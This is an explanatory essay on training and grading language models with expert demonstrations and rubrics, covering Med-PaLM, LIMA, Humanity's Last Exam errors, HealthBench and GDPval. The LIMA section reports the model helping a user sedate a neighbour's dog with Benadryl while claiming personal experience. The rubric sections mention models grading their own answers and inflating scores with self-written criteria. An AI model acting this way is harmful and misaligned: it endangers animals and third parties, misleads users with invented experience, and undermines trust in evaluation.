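Google's Med-PaLM is a well-documented case of expert gating, in which only qualified people write or approve the training examples. It began as Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to follow general instructions. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) report in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* that Flan-PaLM got 67.6% of questions right on MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, over 17 percentage points better than any earlier model. Its answers to ordinary people's health questions were much weaker, so the researchers asked five clinicians to provide example answers.

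### Sixty-five answers and a frozen model

The clinicians worked in the US and the UK and had experience in primary care, surgery, internal medicine and paediatrics. They answered questions drawn at random from three collections of consumer health questions, then discarded any example they considered unsuitable. They usually did this when they felt they couldn't write an ideal answer, for instance because the necessary information wasn't known. That left 65 examples, though the preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), gives 40. Discarding examples presumably kept the quality high, but it also removed questions whose honest answer was that nobody knows.

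The researchers did not change Flan-PaLM's weights. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and prompt tuning places some extra lists, called a soft prompt, in front of the question. These correspond to no actual words. Training adjusts them to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{65}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid P, h_i, x_i),$$

where $P$ is the soft prompt, $h_i$ is an ordinary written prompt with instructions or examples, $x_i$ is the patient's question and $y_i$ is the clinician's answer. This is still behaviour cloning, but only $P$ can change. It contains 1.84 million numbers, about one for every 290,000 parameters in the frozen model, and removing it restores Flan-PaLM exactly.

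Training ran for 200 steps of 32 examples each, which meant going through the 65 available examples nearly 100 times. A clinician then ranked answers from several trained versions and picked the best, because Singhal and colleagues doubted that the loss on unseen answers would match human judgement.

For the evaluation, clinicians wrote reference answers to 140 new questions. A different panel of nine clinicians rated these answers and the two models' answers without knowing the source, with one clinician rating each answer. Laypeople separately judged whether each answer was helpful.

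| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Possibly harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Leaving out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Showing correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Containing inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Helpful, according to laypeople | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

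### What the clinicians' examples taught

Med-PaLM matched the clinicians on consensus and possible harm, but its answers contained inappropriate or incorrect content 13 times as often as theirs. With 140 answers, each of those rates has a standard error of up to about three points, so the rise from 16.1% to 18.7% could be due to chance, but the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is far too large to be.

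Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning made the answers more detailed, which reduced omissions but created more opportunities for mistakes. The 65 examples can hardly have supplied the facts needed for 140 other questions, so the extra detail must have come mostly from what Flan-PaLM already knew. A preliminary experiment in the preprint supports this. Singhal and colleagues tuned another soft prompt on multiple-choice medical questions, again with examples by clinicians, and the model scored 67.2% on MedQA, almost the same as without tuning.

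The model also seems to have learned caution. All three sample answers in the preprint, on ear pain, night sweats and hepatitis A, advise seeing a doctor. Such advice can make an answer safer without making its medical content more accurate. When asked how to stop diarrhoea, a physician wrote three sentences, including a warning not to treat infectious diarrhoea with Imodium. Med-PaLM wrote a much longer answer that listed suitable foods and advised seeing a doctor if the problem lasted, but it left out that warning.

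So the examples taught a style more useful than mere confidence, in which the model answers fully and sends people to a doctor when necessary. They did not teach the model to recognise its own mistakes, although Flan-PaLM's answers already contained some information about those. When Singhal and colleagues sampled 41 answers to each MedQA question and withheld the 45% of questions on which the samples agreed least, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. The researchers list communicating uncertainty among the abilities that still need work.

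None of this shows that the writers had to be clinicians, because no version of Med-PaLM learned from non-experts. A careful layperson with a good health leaflet might have taught the model to be just as thorough and to give the same advice to see a doctor. The researchers did try non-medical worked examples in ordinary written prompts, and concluded that worked examples prime the model to solve such problems and don't add knowledge.

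The next version, Med-PaLM 2, scored 85% on medical exam questions, an improvement of 18 points, according to *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025). *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* attributes Med-PaLM 2's progress to a stronger base model, adaptation to medicine and better prompting.

### A thousand examples for a general assistant

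*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made a similar case for general chat models. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no training on comparisons or rewards. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves. Most of the rest came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction.

Filters rather than experts selected the Stack Exchange answers. Each had to be the top answer to its question, with a score of at least 10 from readers' votes. A program also removed answers that were too short or too long, or that used words such as "I" or "my". The last rule was meant to produce the style of an AI assistant, but it would also have removed answers with phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure".

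Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading models of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 58% of those with Google's Bard. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Adding 30 example conversations, for instance, raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

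In tests with a smaller model, training on filtered Stack Exchange answers raised scores by half a point on a six-point scale compared with training on unfiltered ones. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no further improvement. But the filter selected for both readers' votes and style, and the scores were ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from more accurate examples. Crowdworkers' preferences have the same weakness, as Gudibande and colleagues found with models that had copied ChatGPT's tone.

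In one response, LIMA imitated the manner of an experienced person without having the knowledge. A user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and the model replied, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." It then described the side effects as though from experience.

Later work has narrowed the claim but not rejected it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that the early studies showed only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. Other critics found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which it shouldn't if the model already had the ability and only needed to learn a format.

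Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the dispute with a definition. They measure how much information a model with weights $\theta$ still needs to reach a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

Here $P$ is a computer program that may use the model, and its length includes any training examples or new parameters it contains. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. In their tests, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining,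 much shorter programs reached the same level.

Both sides were therefore partly right, since a little information has a large effect, but a thousand examples may not bring out everything a pretrained model can do. Med-PaLM's tuning added very little information, because anyone with Flan-PaLM could recreate the soft prompt from the clinicians' answers and a short training script. If those answers averaged 150 words, they would total about 60 kilobytes of text.

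The measure counts information without separating style from fact, and a wrong drug dose takes up only a few bytes. Even if adaptation is superficial in this sense, it still matters whether the examples are correct.

### Experts' answers can be wrong too

In the Med-PaLM study, clinicians rated 5.7% of the answers written by other clinicians as possibly harmful. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of expert writing, with 2,500 questions by specialists in many subjects.

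In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human experts and AI to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% (± 3.7 points) of these questions. The exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

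FutureHouse blames the incentives behind the exam, which was designed to defeat language models. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the organisers keep only questions that leading models fail. If the models answer 80% of the other 95 correctly, 19 sound questions remain, along with nearly all 5 faulty ones. About a fifth of the official answers in the finished exam are then wrong. A developer who selects expert demonstrations because the current model disagrees with them risks concentrating errors in the same way.

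The exam's organisers then did their own check and, by September 2025, put the error rate at 18%. On a health-focused subset, the rate rose from 18% to 25% if one expert's dissent was enough to count an answer as wrong. Some of the "errors" are therefore disagreements between experts. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

Expert gating therefore requires both a qualified writer and a competent reviewer who has enough time to check the answer properly.

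### What a grade adds to a demonstration

The Med-PaLM study used clinicians to grade answers as well as write them. The graders found inappropriate or incorrect content in nearly a fifth of the model's answers, which the writers never saw. The study did not use their ratings for training, but developers can use such grades as rewards.

Suppose a model with policy $\pi_\theta$ writes an answer $y$ to question $x$, and a grader gives it a score $r(x,y)$. A common form of reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters in the direction

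$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is the average score of the model's answers to that question. The bracket $r(x,y)-b$ is the advantage, which behaviour cloning in effect fixes at 1. If three answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. Copying a clinician's answer lowers the probability of the model's own mistakes only indirectly.

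If the model never writes the correct dose, a grader can't reward it. A demonstration can supply the missing fact, although training a model on facts it doesn't know can also teach it to guess.

### Physicians who write the marking scheme

This work has moved from writing answers towards judging them, as in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to the comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians had practised in 60 countries, and *TheraAgent* (2026) says the work took a year.

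Each criterion is worth positive or negative points. An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. If a question has criteria worth 10, 5 and −8 points, an answer that meets the first and third scores 2 out of 15, or 13%.

GPT-4.1 applies the physicians' criteria to new answers, so the physicians don't have to read every one. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

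OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers, and those written without help scored lowest. Physicians could still improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' answers. On this evidence, training those two models to copy physicians' unaided answers would make them worse by HealthBench's standard.

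But that standard may favour models, because an answer that covers more points can meet more criteria. Busy physicians tend to be brief, as was the one who answered the question about diarrhoea. GPT-4.1 also graded all the answers, including its own.

### Professionals who compare finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, October 2025) extends expert grading to 44 occupations, including law, finance and software. Its 1,320 tasks come from professionals' real work. These professionals needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Unlike the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, every task went through at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

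For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Grading took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 for doing the task, so a developer could buy nearly four grades for the price of one demonstration.

The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that graders err independently, two graders who are each right 82% of the time would agree that often:

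$$0.82^2+0.18^2\approx0.71.$$

The majority vote of three such graders would be right about 91% of the time, though it would not correct a mistake that most of them share.

Expert graders also respond to presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, and experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Its particular strength was appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5's was accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work, and in about 3% the expert called its mistakes catastrophic. A record of only wins and losses would not distinguish a catastrophic mistake from a narrow defeat.

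### Stricter rules in 2026

Several projects in 2026 adopted stricter expert selection or grading. *Xpertbench* (2026) required three years of practice, an exam in the expert's field and a trial task. Its experts hold 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked in turn on the criteria for each task, at $44 to $74 per expert. ClinConsensus gives every medical case 30 criteria, and an answer that meets too few of them gets no credit, so a model can't earn points for a long answer that misses most of what matters.

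Experts can also approve criteria instead of writing them. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each proposed criterion, which needs two votes to be kept.

Splitting a judgement into small questions seems to make grading more consistent. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared automated grading of health advice with the judgements of six medical experts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.43 when the program judged answers by broad principles and 0.79 when it used a tree of yes-or-no questions.

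### Experts' criteria against machine-written ones

Some studies directly compare expert and non-expert marking criteria, though not training answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that in one test, RubricBench, an automated judge was about 27% more accurate when experts' criteria replaced a model's. The survey also describes a benchmark in which a model gave inflated scores because it used criteria it had written itself. If a model hasn't learned that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, it will probably leave the warning out of both its answer and its marking criteria.

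*FinAutoRubric* (2026), a finance study, suggests the opposite. For each of 45 questions, three experienced analysts each chose between a set of criteria written by experts and one generated by a program. They didn't know which was which, though the two sets used visibly different point scales. The analysts mostly preferred the program's version. On the 18 questions where that version was longer, they chose it in 39 of 54 judgements.

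The results need not conflict. The analysts judged which criteria seemed better without a reference answer, so they may have preferred a list because it was longer and more detailed. RubricBench measured whether the resulting grades were right, so it is the better evidence on whether experts' knowledge improves grading.
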